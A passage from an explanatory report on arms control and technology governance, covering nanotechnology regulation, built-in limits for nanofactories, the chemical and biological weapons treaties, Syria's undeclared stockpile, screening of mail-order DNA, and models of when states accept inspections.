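The United States chose a one-off survey. A 2017 rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law, required manufacturers and processors to report certain nanoscale materials to the EPA once, and requires them to notify it before making or processing new ones. The rule exempts small companies and covers only materials that have new properties because of their size, so companies have to judge whether their own products' properties are new. Unlike annual declarations, a one-off report cannot show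 how much material is in circulation several years later. The EPA also regulates individual products, such as the nanotube it restricted in July 2026.

### The campaign for a moratorium

Before any of these registers existed, a group of campaigners had wanted governments to stop the industry. In March 2002, researchers from Rice University in Texas told a meeting at the EPA that nanoparticles accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells could absorb them. One of the researchers, Mark Wiesner, asked whether carbon nanotubes would turn out to be "the next best thing to sliced bread or the next asbestos". Like asbestos fibres, nanotubes are long and needle-like. Wiesner also said that nanotubes tended to clump together, so they did not pose much of a threat at the time.

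In response to the meeting, ETC Group called on the heads of state due to meet in Johannesburg that August to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and start a global assessment of their effects on health, the environment and society. It argued that companies were selling the particles by the tonne while no regulator had a policy on their safety. One American firm had shipped more than 250 tons of zinc oxide nanoparticles in the previous year. The summit did not declare a moratorium.

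ETC Group repeated its demand in a longer report. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American policy group, replied in February 2003 with *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN*. The group argued that biotechnology, nanomaterials and atom-by-atom manufacturing were different technologies that needed separate rules. It warned that a global shutdown would push research underground and could create a dangerous black market.

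The need for separate rules was a good point, but the rest of the reply did not address ETC Group's demand. It condemned a halt to "all research and development", but the demand it quoted was for a halt to commercial production of new nanomaterials. The warning about a black market concerned atom-by-atom manufacturing, which did not exist, and had little bearing on whether a company should be selling untested particles in sunscreen.

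ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (April 2003) went further, calling for a mandatory moratorium that covered nanomaterials made in laboratories as well as those on sale. It cited two recent studies in which nanotubes damaged the lungs of mice, and criticized regulators for not testing small particles of a substance if they had already approved larger ones.

The British government commissioned the two academies' study two months later. In their report, published in July 2004, the academies saw "no case for the moratorium" on either laboratory work or commercial production, provided that governments improved regulation and research. They thought many nanotechnologies posed no new health risk. Almost all the concern was about particles and tubes that were free to move rather than fixed inside a material such as plastic.

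The academies recommended strict controls on free nanoparticles. Factories and laboratories should treat them as hazardous and keep them out of waste as far as possible. Consumer products should not contain them until a scientific committee had assessed their safety. Regulators should treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance. Some companies were already using free nanoparticles in pilot projects to clean up pollution, for example in groundwater. The academies wanted governments to prohibit this until research showed that the likely benefits outweighed the risks.

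ETC Group welcomed most of the report, but thought the academies had rejected a moratorium for political rather than scientific reasons. Its *UK Report* (2004) asked whether requiring a safety assessment before sale amounted to a "de facto moratorium". It might have for new consumer products, at least until the committees had caught up. The ban on releasing particles into groundwater would have been a moratorium on one use. But the academies would have let laboratories keep working and factories keep making materials with the particles embedded in them.

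Their narrower proposal was also easier to enforce than a general ban, which would have required inspectors to find nanomaterials among all the other powders that industry uses. A ban on putting nanomaterials into groundwater applies to a small number of projects, which usually need permission from an environmental regulator anyway.

The British government published its response to the report in March 2005 (Hansard 2005). No general moratorium followed, in Britain or elsewhere. Some of the academies' ideas became law, but slowly. Cosmetics in the EU have had to identify nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since 2013, and REACH requirements specific to nanomaterials came 16 years after the academies asked for nanoparticles to be treated as new substances.

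In the meantime, production grew. ETC Group counted 55 companies making carbon nanotubes in 2002, when one American supplier charged $80 a gram and a Japanese firm was aiming for 120 tons a year. World capacity is now more than 5,000 tons. A halt would probably have been easier to supervise in 2002, before nanotubes became a standard ingredient of car batteries, but there was much less evidence then to persuade a government to order one.

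### Machines with limits built in

The debate about Drexler's machines began with the possibility of an accident. If a machine could copy itself from ordinary materials, and its copies could do the same, they might multiply out of control. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). This became known as the "grey goo" scenario. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up the technology altogether, along with some kinds of biotechnology and information technology (Hughes, 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*).

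The British academies found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future, and nobody has built one since. Supporters of the idea had nevertheless started to write safety rules for them. The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that Drexler co-founded, held a workshop in California in February 1999 and published guidelines based on it. The version of June 2000 proposed several limits that designers could build into the machines:

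- The machine would depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so one that escaped would run out.
- It would need instructions broadcast from outside in order to copy itself, so the operator could stop it by turning off the transmitter.
- Any blueprint on board would be encrypted in such a way that a single copying error scrambled it. The machines could then not evolve, because a mutant would have no usable design.
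- It would stop working on a fixed date, and it would keep a record of the copies it made.

These measures mainly help prevent accidents. They depend on the designer wanting to include them, and the guidelines were voluntary. The institute suggested that later versions might become law, with laboratory certificates and random inspections, but it warned that very strict rules could drive research underground.

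In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also tried to deal with deliberate misuse. Their plan replaced free-floating machines with tiny devices fixed inside a "nanofactory" about the size of a microwave oven. The devices would join atoms into small blocks, and the factory would join these into larger and larger ones until it had a finished product. Since everything would go through one control panel, the designers could make the factory reject any product not on an approved list.

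Each factory would need permission from a central controller before making anything. Approved designs would carry a cryptographic signature, a code that outsiders cannot forge, and the factory would reject a design without one. A factory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself, and the controller could remotely shut down every factory of a given model if someone found a flaw in it. Members of the public could invent new products from ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each, which would be too large for designing a new machine that joins atoms.

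In this plan, regulators would focus on the factories and worry less about most products, because a car made in a nanofactory cannot make another car. Phoenix and Treder even wanted the approved factories to be cheap and common, since people who could easily get one would have less reason to build their own. They believed the controls could be "virtually unbreakable". Jacobstein (2006) was less confident about built-in limits in general, and conceded in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most of them.

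### Limits on military uses

Armed forces might be that kind of adversary, and a government could refuse to connect its factories to anyone else's controller. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann surveyed military research in the United States and elsewhere, and considered which uses states should limit before anyone deployed them. His later book, *Military Nanotechnology*, covers tiny sensors and computers, lighter materials for weapons, autonomous systems of many sizes, and implants in soldiers' bodies. He assesses them by criteria such as whether they would undermine existing treaties or start new arms races.

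Altmann recommended limits on particular military systems, such as very small robots, rather than on nanotechnology as a whole. Such limits are easier to verify. An inspector can measure whether a robot is below a permitted size without knowing how its parts were made. Finding the robots is harder, because a state could store thousands of them in a small space. Some other uses would be difficult to check even with full access. A stronger, lighter material could be used in a tank or a delivery van, and an inspector looking for implants would have to examine soldiers' bodies.

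A treaty on the manufacturing technology itself would face the same dual-use problem on a larger scale. Jacobstein compared atom-by-atom manufacturing to the chemical industry rather than to chemical weapons, and thought it would be wrong to add the whole technology to a weapons treaty. Nasu and Faunce (2010), in *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry*, found that no specific body of international law comprehensively covered weapons that use nanotechnology.

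### Looking for the chokepoint

Restricting raw materials would not have helped regulators control nanotechnology. Jacobstein argued that governments can partly control nuclear technology by limiting access to uranium and plutonium, but that a mature form of atom-by-atom manufacturing could use carbon, which is available everywhere.

Designers could try to create the missing scarcity by making the machines depend on an artificial "vitamin." If only one licensed plant made it, regulators could count shipments much as the IAEA counts uranium. But unlike uranium, which is necessary because of physics, the vitamin would be necessary only because a designer had chosen to require it, and someone else could build a different machine that didn't need it.

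The factories themselves look easier to regulate, at least at first. Building the first nanofactory would probably require unusual equipment and expertise, and a government might be able to watch the few laboratories that had them. That opportunity might not last. Phoenix and Treder expected a second, independent project to be far easier than the first. They also admitted that anyone who found a way to make unapproved products could build an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it.

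Drexler had calculated that a tabletop factory could make a duplicate in an hour. At that rate, one unrestricted factory would become 1,024 after ten hours and more than 16 million after a day, if the owner could supply them. If each factory weighed 10 kilograms, the first 1,024 would need about 10 tonnes of material, which a small business could obtain, while the 16 million would need nearly 170,000 tonnes and a great deal of power. An observer might well notice operations on that scale, but by then a thousand factories could already be in separate buildings.

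## What do chemicals and pathogens show about small and widely used materials?

Drexler's machines are hypothetical, but bacteria and viruses already copy themselves from common ingredients. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to make or keep them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for poisons. Both treaties cover physical materials that can do great harm in small amounts, and ordinary industries use much of the same equipment. The chemical treaty has its own inspectors, who have carried out more than 8,400 inspections, but the biological treaty has no inspectors.

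### Three lists of chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects both weapons sites and working chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a chemical's schedule depends on its value for weapons and how much industry needs it.

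Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons but also have some legitimate uses, though industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because an operator might be able to convert the plant to make weapons.

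OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the treaty's rule that each state must declare its relevant chemicals and plants every year. Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check the declarations and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. In the table below, the notice periods come from India's National Authority, the office that deals with the inspectors there, and the other figures come from OPCW's 2024 annual report (2025).

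| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Inspections in 2024 | Average inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 120 hours | 137 | 8 |

The plants in the last row are the most numerous. Roughly 4,000 of them are open to inspection, and visiting each one once at the 2024 rate would take about thirty years. The OPCW plans to increase its industry inspections from 200 in 2025 to 241 in 2027.

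The treaty also has weight thresholds, like the chemical laws that apply to nanomaterials. A plant has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. This threshold is reasonable for spotting an army's supplier, but terrorists need much less. In 1995 a Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin.

Chlorine is on none of the lists because water companies and factories use so much of it. The treaty still bans its use as a weapon, since any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a forbidden purpose. However, inspectors cannot measure intentions. Riot control agents such as CS gas present a similar problem. Police may use them, but their use in war is banned, and states do not have to accept regular inspections of their stocks. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General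 to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) says that inspectors therefore cannot verify that only police use them. Laboratories found CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best on declared stockpiles. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Fourteen states declared 97 weapons factories, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses. By August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 weapons-related inspections and 4,891 industry inspections.

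### How to inspect a factory without learning its recipes

The chemical industry's trade associations helped negotiate the treaty's inspection rules, even though companies had reason to oppose inspections that could reveal useful information to competitors. Several governments also ran trial inspections at real factories before the treaty was finished.

Those rules limit what inspectors can learn. A plant manager can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty, or negotiate over which rooms and records inspectors see. Inspectors can set their analysis software to check a sample only against a library of relevant chemicals, so that it doesn't identify the rest of the mixture. The OPCW also classifies information from states. Its annual report refers to one of the eight states that declared stockpiles only as "a State Party", because that state asked the organisation to treat its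 name as highly protected.

Any member with more serious suspicions about another can demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in that member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it.

The right to request a challenge inspection is stronger on paper than the powers the IAEA has under most of its agreements, but no state has ever used it. A government that requested one might have to reveal intelligence, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a request in return. The United States weakened the rule further with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

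### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared a stockpile, and an international operation removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed.

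The declaration was false, and inspectors kept finding gaps in it. By May 2026 they had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. The OPCW also documented many chemical attacks in Syria after the country joined the treaty, and blamed several on the Syrian armed forces. The team that the OPCW set up in 2018 to identify the attackers could not enter Syria until February 2025.

After President Assad fled in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors visit suspected sites and interview former weapons experts. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, according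 to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By then the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration in June 2026, adding a production plant, two storage sites, a chemical for making nerve agents and some empty munitions. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first since 2014.

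Physical evidence did help. Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents, and the bombs were still there to find more than a decade after Syria had supposedly given them all up. But objects can also disappear. After the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, they vanished, and Syria's army is investigating. Air strikes and threats have also repeatedly interrupted the inspectors' work.

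The figure of 100% destroyed was accurate only for what Syria had declared. Inspectors suspected for years that the declared total was wrong, but no state demanded a challenge inspection to find out. As in Iraq in 1991, they learned much more after the government that had hidden the weapons could no longer keep inspectors out.

### Counting things that grow

At least the Syrian bombs did not multiply. With a living organism, even a complete and honest count soon goes out of date. If there is enough food, the amount grows like this:

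**final weight = starting weight × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)**

If brewer's yeast doubled every two hours, a millionth of a gram would need 30 doublings, or 60 hours, to become a kilogram. Real cultures slow down as they run out of food, but a brewer can add more.

The kind of accounting that the IAEA uses for plutonium does not work for pathogens, because they can reproduce. If someone takes a drop from a bacterial culture, the culture can grow back, and the amount in storage will match the records. The 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium also has no useful equivalent, since a few living cells may be enough to start a new culture.

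Laboratories track pathogens by counting vials. This helps them notice when a vial is missing, but they learn little about how much of a pathogen anyone has grown. The counts can also be wrong. In 2009, a US Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland checked its freezers and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database.

The equipment is no easier to interpret. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes under controlled conditions, can make vaccines, beer or a biological weapon, and an operator can clean it between batches. After the 1991 war, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors became suspicious partly because Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow microbes, in 1988. This was far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not explain what had happened to about 17 tonnes of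 it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents.

So biological inspection can work, even though nobody can count the organisms. But those inspectors had the backing of the Security Council, access to foreign suppliers' records and years to investigate, in a country that had just lost a war. A treaty among equals probably wouldn't give its inspectors the same advantages.

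### Why the germ treaty has no inspectors

The diplomats who wrote the Biological Weapons Convention did not try to solve these problems. The United States had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, seeing little military value in them, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The treaty lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

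The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

In 1995, states began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some vaccine plants, and to accept visits to them. It also provided for investigations when one state accused another of cheating.

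In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, and would also put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. These objections sound contradictory, but they can both be right. If a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant, a visitor may learn a lot about vaccines and very little about weapons. (Other technologies, not all of them physical, pose the same problem.)

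Trade secrets are also harder to protect when living organisms make the product. A swab from a drug company's fermenter might pick up the microbe that makes the drug, which a competitor could then grow, whereas a swab from a chemical plant might only identify an ingredient.

Biodefence also made inspection difficult, because researchers who develop protection against a weapon sometimes need to study it. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the US government had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, partly to see whether it would produce a detectable signature. The plant made only harmless microbes, and officials said the work was defensive. An inspector might have found it hard to judge whether that was true, and other states might have used similar explanations for offensive work.

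That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed in that form. Russia and several developing countries had also made agreement harder. Russia wanted narrower definitions, and the developing countries wanted looser controls on exports of biological equipment. A weaker but workable protocol might have passed if the United States had supported it. Any protocol would have missed more than the chemical treaty does because of the biology involved, but leaving the biological weapons treaty with no inspectors at all was a political choice.

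Chemical inspectors also had an easier first job. They could start by counting declared bombs and watching their owners destroy them. This work helped them build a staff and a routine before they took on harder cases. No state had openly handed over a biological stockpile of comparable size.

### The talks in 2026

Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that the biological weapons treaty still has no independent body that can inspect its 189 members. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many submit nothing, and nobody checks what the others submit.

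A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the treaty, covering seven areas that include compliance and verification. It had only five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by NTI, an American security non-profit. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science, but they still disagreed about transfers of biological materials and equipment, much as they had in 2001. Some states wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers.

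UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group in Geneva on 7 December 2026 that the treaty had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027, where members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Even if they reach an agreement there, the treaty would probably still be far from having an inspectorate like the OPCW's.

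### Buying DNA by mail

Without inspectors, governments have looked for a chokepoint, and the most promising one is the supply of made-to-order DNA. DNA carries an organism's genetic instructions in a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, which can be written as four letters and stored in a text file. Researchers usually send the sequence they need to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. Most orders are for ordinary medical and biological research, but in 2002 American scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from its published sequence, using DNA they had bought by mail.

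A fairly small number of companies make most of this DNA. Many of the largest belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to screen orders in two ways:

- **The sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. A specialist then examines any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
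- **The customer.** The company checks who the buyer is, whether the institution is real and whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

Screening is done by a company, which a regulator can inspect because it has an address, customer records and parcels to send. Unlike a uranium enrichment plant, though, the company is a chokepoint only if it checks its orders. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster than one that screens.

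The United States tried to change those incentives through research funding. A framework published in 2024 would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and also paused some risky virus research. The deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, again called for mandatory screening at federally funded institutions, this time with enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own assurances.

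A rule tied to federal grants would not cover suppliers with only private customers. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening a legal duty for suppliers. The European Commission had proposed a similar duty in December 2025, in its Biotech Act. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. Because DNA is light and easy to post, some customers may respond to a strict rule in one country by ordering from another.

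Benchtop synthesisers could weaken the chokepoint because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without an outside company seeing what it makes. Regulators could require manufacturers to check who buys the machines and to build screening into them. As with the proposed nanofactories, built-in screening would work only if every manufacturer included it and owners could not remove it. The machines also need special chemicals, and regulators might be able to monitor who buys those.

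AI creates a different problem for screening, because software that looks for known dangerous sequences may not recognise an AI-designed one with the same effect. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this on computers, without making any proteins, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. Screening tools missed many AI-designed variants of known toxins. After their developers updated them, the tools caught about 97% of the variants the team thought most likely to work. The developers will have to keep updating the tools as design software improves.

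### The smallpox in the storeroom

Governments have probably controlled smallpox more successfully than any other pathogen. Vaccination eradicated the disease by 1980, and laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official stores, in the United States and Russia, which the World Health Organization inspects. But in 2014 government scientists clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

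Destroying the official stocks would not remove the virus's genetic sequence from the databases and journals that have held it since the 1990s. Making a virus from its sequence takes far more skill and equipment than copying a file, and many microbes die if nobody looks after them. These differences help regulators, and DNA screening relies on some of them. But someone can take a sample of a pathogen and leave the rest in the freezer, just as someone can steal a program without deleting the original. To be sure of eliminating either, a government would have to find every copy, because any one it missed could be used to replace the rest.

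## Which features besides physical form decide whether a technology can be inspected?

Uranium, sarin and anthrax are all physical, but international inspectors check for uranium and sarin and not for anthrax. This is partly because living things multiply and partly because of the politics of 2001. Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general explanation and also apply it to warships, pickup trucks and software. They argue that two features of a technology affect the prospects for arms control, and both can work against a physical technology.

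One feature is distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell military use from civilian use. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more monitoring a treaty needs. The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors will learn more about things the treaty does not cover when the technology is more widely used.

### Battleships and drone factories

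Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian versions are by what it looks like, how it is made, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted for war. Battleships were easy to recognise because they had heavy armour and very large guns, and shipyards often built them to special designs, while merchant ships were simpler and came off production lines. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' fleets without inspections, because intelligence services could work out what a shipyard was building.

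Chemicals are much harder to tell apart. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless and odourless liquids, so an inspector needs a sample to distinguish them. Physical form seems to help an observer most when an object's purpose dictates its shape, as with a battleship, which needs guns. It seems to help less with a fermenter, which looks the same whatever is growing in it.

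Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheap it is, since cheap technologies spread. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and let foreign inspectors into civilian factories to check that nobody was making them. The inspectors would also see how many drones of every kind the country could produce in a war, and which buildings an enemy should bomb to stop production. They might also learn trade secrets, such as the design of a power system. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns far less about the rest of the country's armed forces.

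### Twenty-nine episodes

To test the argument, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, in the industrial era. They checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure it included every technology that states had limited. They then wrote a case study of each technology and scored it high or low on both features. Five technologies changed category over time and appear twice, which makes 29 episodes.

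| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Niche | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites |
| Hard to tell apart | Niche | Agreements possible, with intrusive inspections or narrow rules | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemicals |
| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | Agreements possible, with few inspections or tight limits on inspectors | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
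| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | Almost no agreements | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

The record mostly fits these predictions. States have limited machine guns, laser weapons and land mines without routine inspections, relying largely on their own intelligence gathering. When they did let inspectors check widely used weapons, they often restricted where the inspectors could go. After the Korean War, for example, inspection teams could count incoming weapons only at designated ports.

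The five episodes in the bottom row are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe count only one agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Four of the five technologies are physical. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is a cheap and effective weapon, and its crew can turn it back into an ordinary truck by removing the gun.

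Drones moved into this group even though they were still physical objects. In 1987 a group of supplier countries agreed to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Until 2006 nearly all drones were military aircraft such as the American Predator, which needed a large support operation. That year US regulators issued the first commercial drone licence, and cheap civilian models followed that armies could also use. States did not agree on any new limits, and by 2012 the export rules covered only 7% of drone systems.

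These results are good evidence that being physical is not enough to make a technology controllable. They provide much less evidence about whether being digital makes control harder, because cyber weapons are the only purely digital technology among the 29 episodes.

### Rockets before and after 1970

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to limit long-range rockets in the 1960s but succeeded in the 1970s, which allows a comparison within a single technology. Early on, each country used much the same rockets for war and for space. A modified Soviet missile put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit in 1957, and modified American missiles carried some of the first American astronauts. In 1962 US intelligence reported that it had identified the main sites of the Soviet space programme. But the missile programme shared those rockets and launch sites, so finding the sites did not reveal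 what the rockets were for.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides. The freeze would have allowed unlimited production of space rockets, which a country could have stockpiled as spare missiles. The plan therefore required each side to declare its rocket factories, explain what each space rocket was for, announce launches in advance and let observers examine rockets before they took off. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

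Over the next few years, missiles and space rockets became less alike. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so armed forces put them in hardened underground silos, and later on special trucks, and increasingly used solid fuel. Space rockets grew larger, still ran mostly on liquid fuel, and spent days being prepared on well-known launch pads. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in the 1970s the two countries agreed to missile limits that each could check with its own satellites.

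Vaynman and Volpe point out that the 1971 intelligence estimate emphasised differences between the rockets themselves, which counts against better satellites as the explanation for the change. Politics is harder to rule out. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. By the 1970s it had caught up. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both governments also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

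American officials also doubted their own proposal, privately concluding that some of the inspections might reveal secrets about US warheads and would not be in the country's interest. The freeze might therefore have failed even if missiles had already looked different from space rockets. The change in appearance removed one obstacle to an agreement, but we cannot conclude from this history that it was the decisive one.

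### Repairing a satellite or wrecking it

Talks on anti-satellite weapons make a better comparison because they involved the same two governments at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement limiting missiles in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks, which had begun in 1978, were making no progress.

Satellites were once easy to identify. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst found that public information about a Soviet satellite's orbit and radio signals was usually enough to work out its purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no system for inspecting satellites, and US officials thought their own intelligence could detect a serious violation.

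During the 1970s spacecraft became better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the Space Shuttle, which the United States was then building. The Americans replied that the shuttle was a civilian craft, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. The talks had already stalled when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 worsened relations.

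Closer inspection might have settled the argument, but by then satellites were also guiding conventional forces and serving businesses. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could create an "unacceptable risk". Another round of talks failed between 1987 and 1989. The same governments did not oppose inspections in general, since in 1987 they agreed to intrusive ones for a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles.

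Even so, a government that does not want a ban can always say that it could not verify one. Reagan wanted to build missile defences, and an orbiting laser that could shoot down missiles could also destroy satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested anti-satellite weapons by 1985. Verifying a ban would have been difficult, but that difficulty may also have given Reagan a convenient reason to oppose one.

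### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, meaning that its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In 1967 a senior American official wrote that the United States could often find nuclear facilities without inspections but usually could not tell what went on inside them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore needed inspectors inside the buildings.

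States could accept nuclear inspections because the nuclear industry does only a few things, mostly in separate places. Inspectors who check a plant's accounts and seals learn about its uranium, but almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. President Johnson tried to calm fears of industrial spying by offering to open America's peaceful nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

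If this is right, nuclear safeguards have succeeded partly because the nuclear industry is isolated, as well as because the material is scarce and radioactive. Vaynman and Volpe accept that even in an isolated industry, inspections can help an enemy plan an attack on the nuclear plants themselves. Iran, whose nuclear sites were bombed in 2025, has more reason to worry about that than West Germany did.

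### How much must an inspector see?

The conflict between monitoring a rival and exposing oneself to it extends beyond dual-use technology. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that states spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to arm less, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its forces, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

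They model two states, one that might secretly build new weapons and one that watches it. Suppose the watching state has only its spies and satellites. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, a deal can hold if:

**(chance that arming succeeds + chance that it fails × chance of detection) × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from the weapons − cost of arming**

The left side is what a state that cheats can expect to lose, because the deal ends if the weapons appear or if the watching state detects the attempt. The value of the deal is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance.

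Suppose the deal is worth 10, new weapons would bring a gain of 60, and an attempt to build them costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain from cheating is 5. If the other side's spies have a 20% chance of detecting a failed attempt, the expected loss is 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches about 44%.

Inspectors might raise that chance to 50%. But while looking for the banned weapons, they might also discover where the inspected state's defences are weak, and the watching state might then gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. A state that expects this will not let the inspectors in. In some cases, any access thorough enough to deter cheating is also too dangerous for the inspected state, so no deal is possible.

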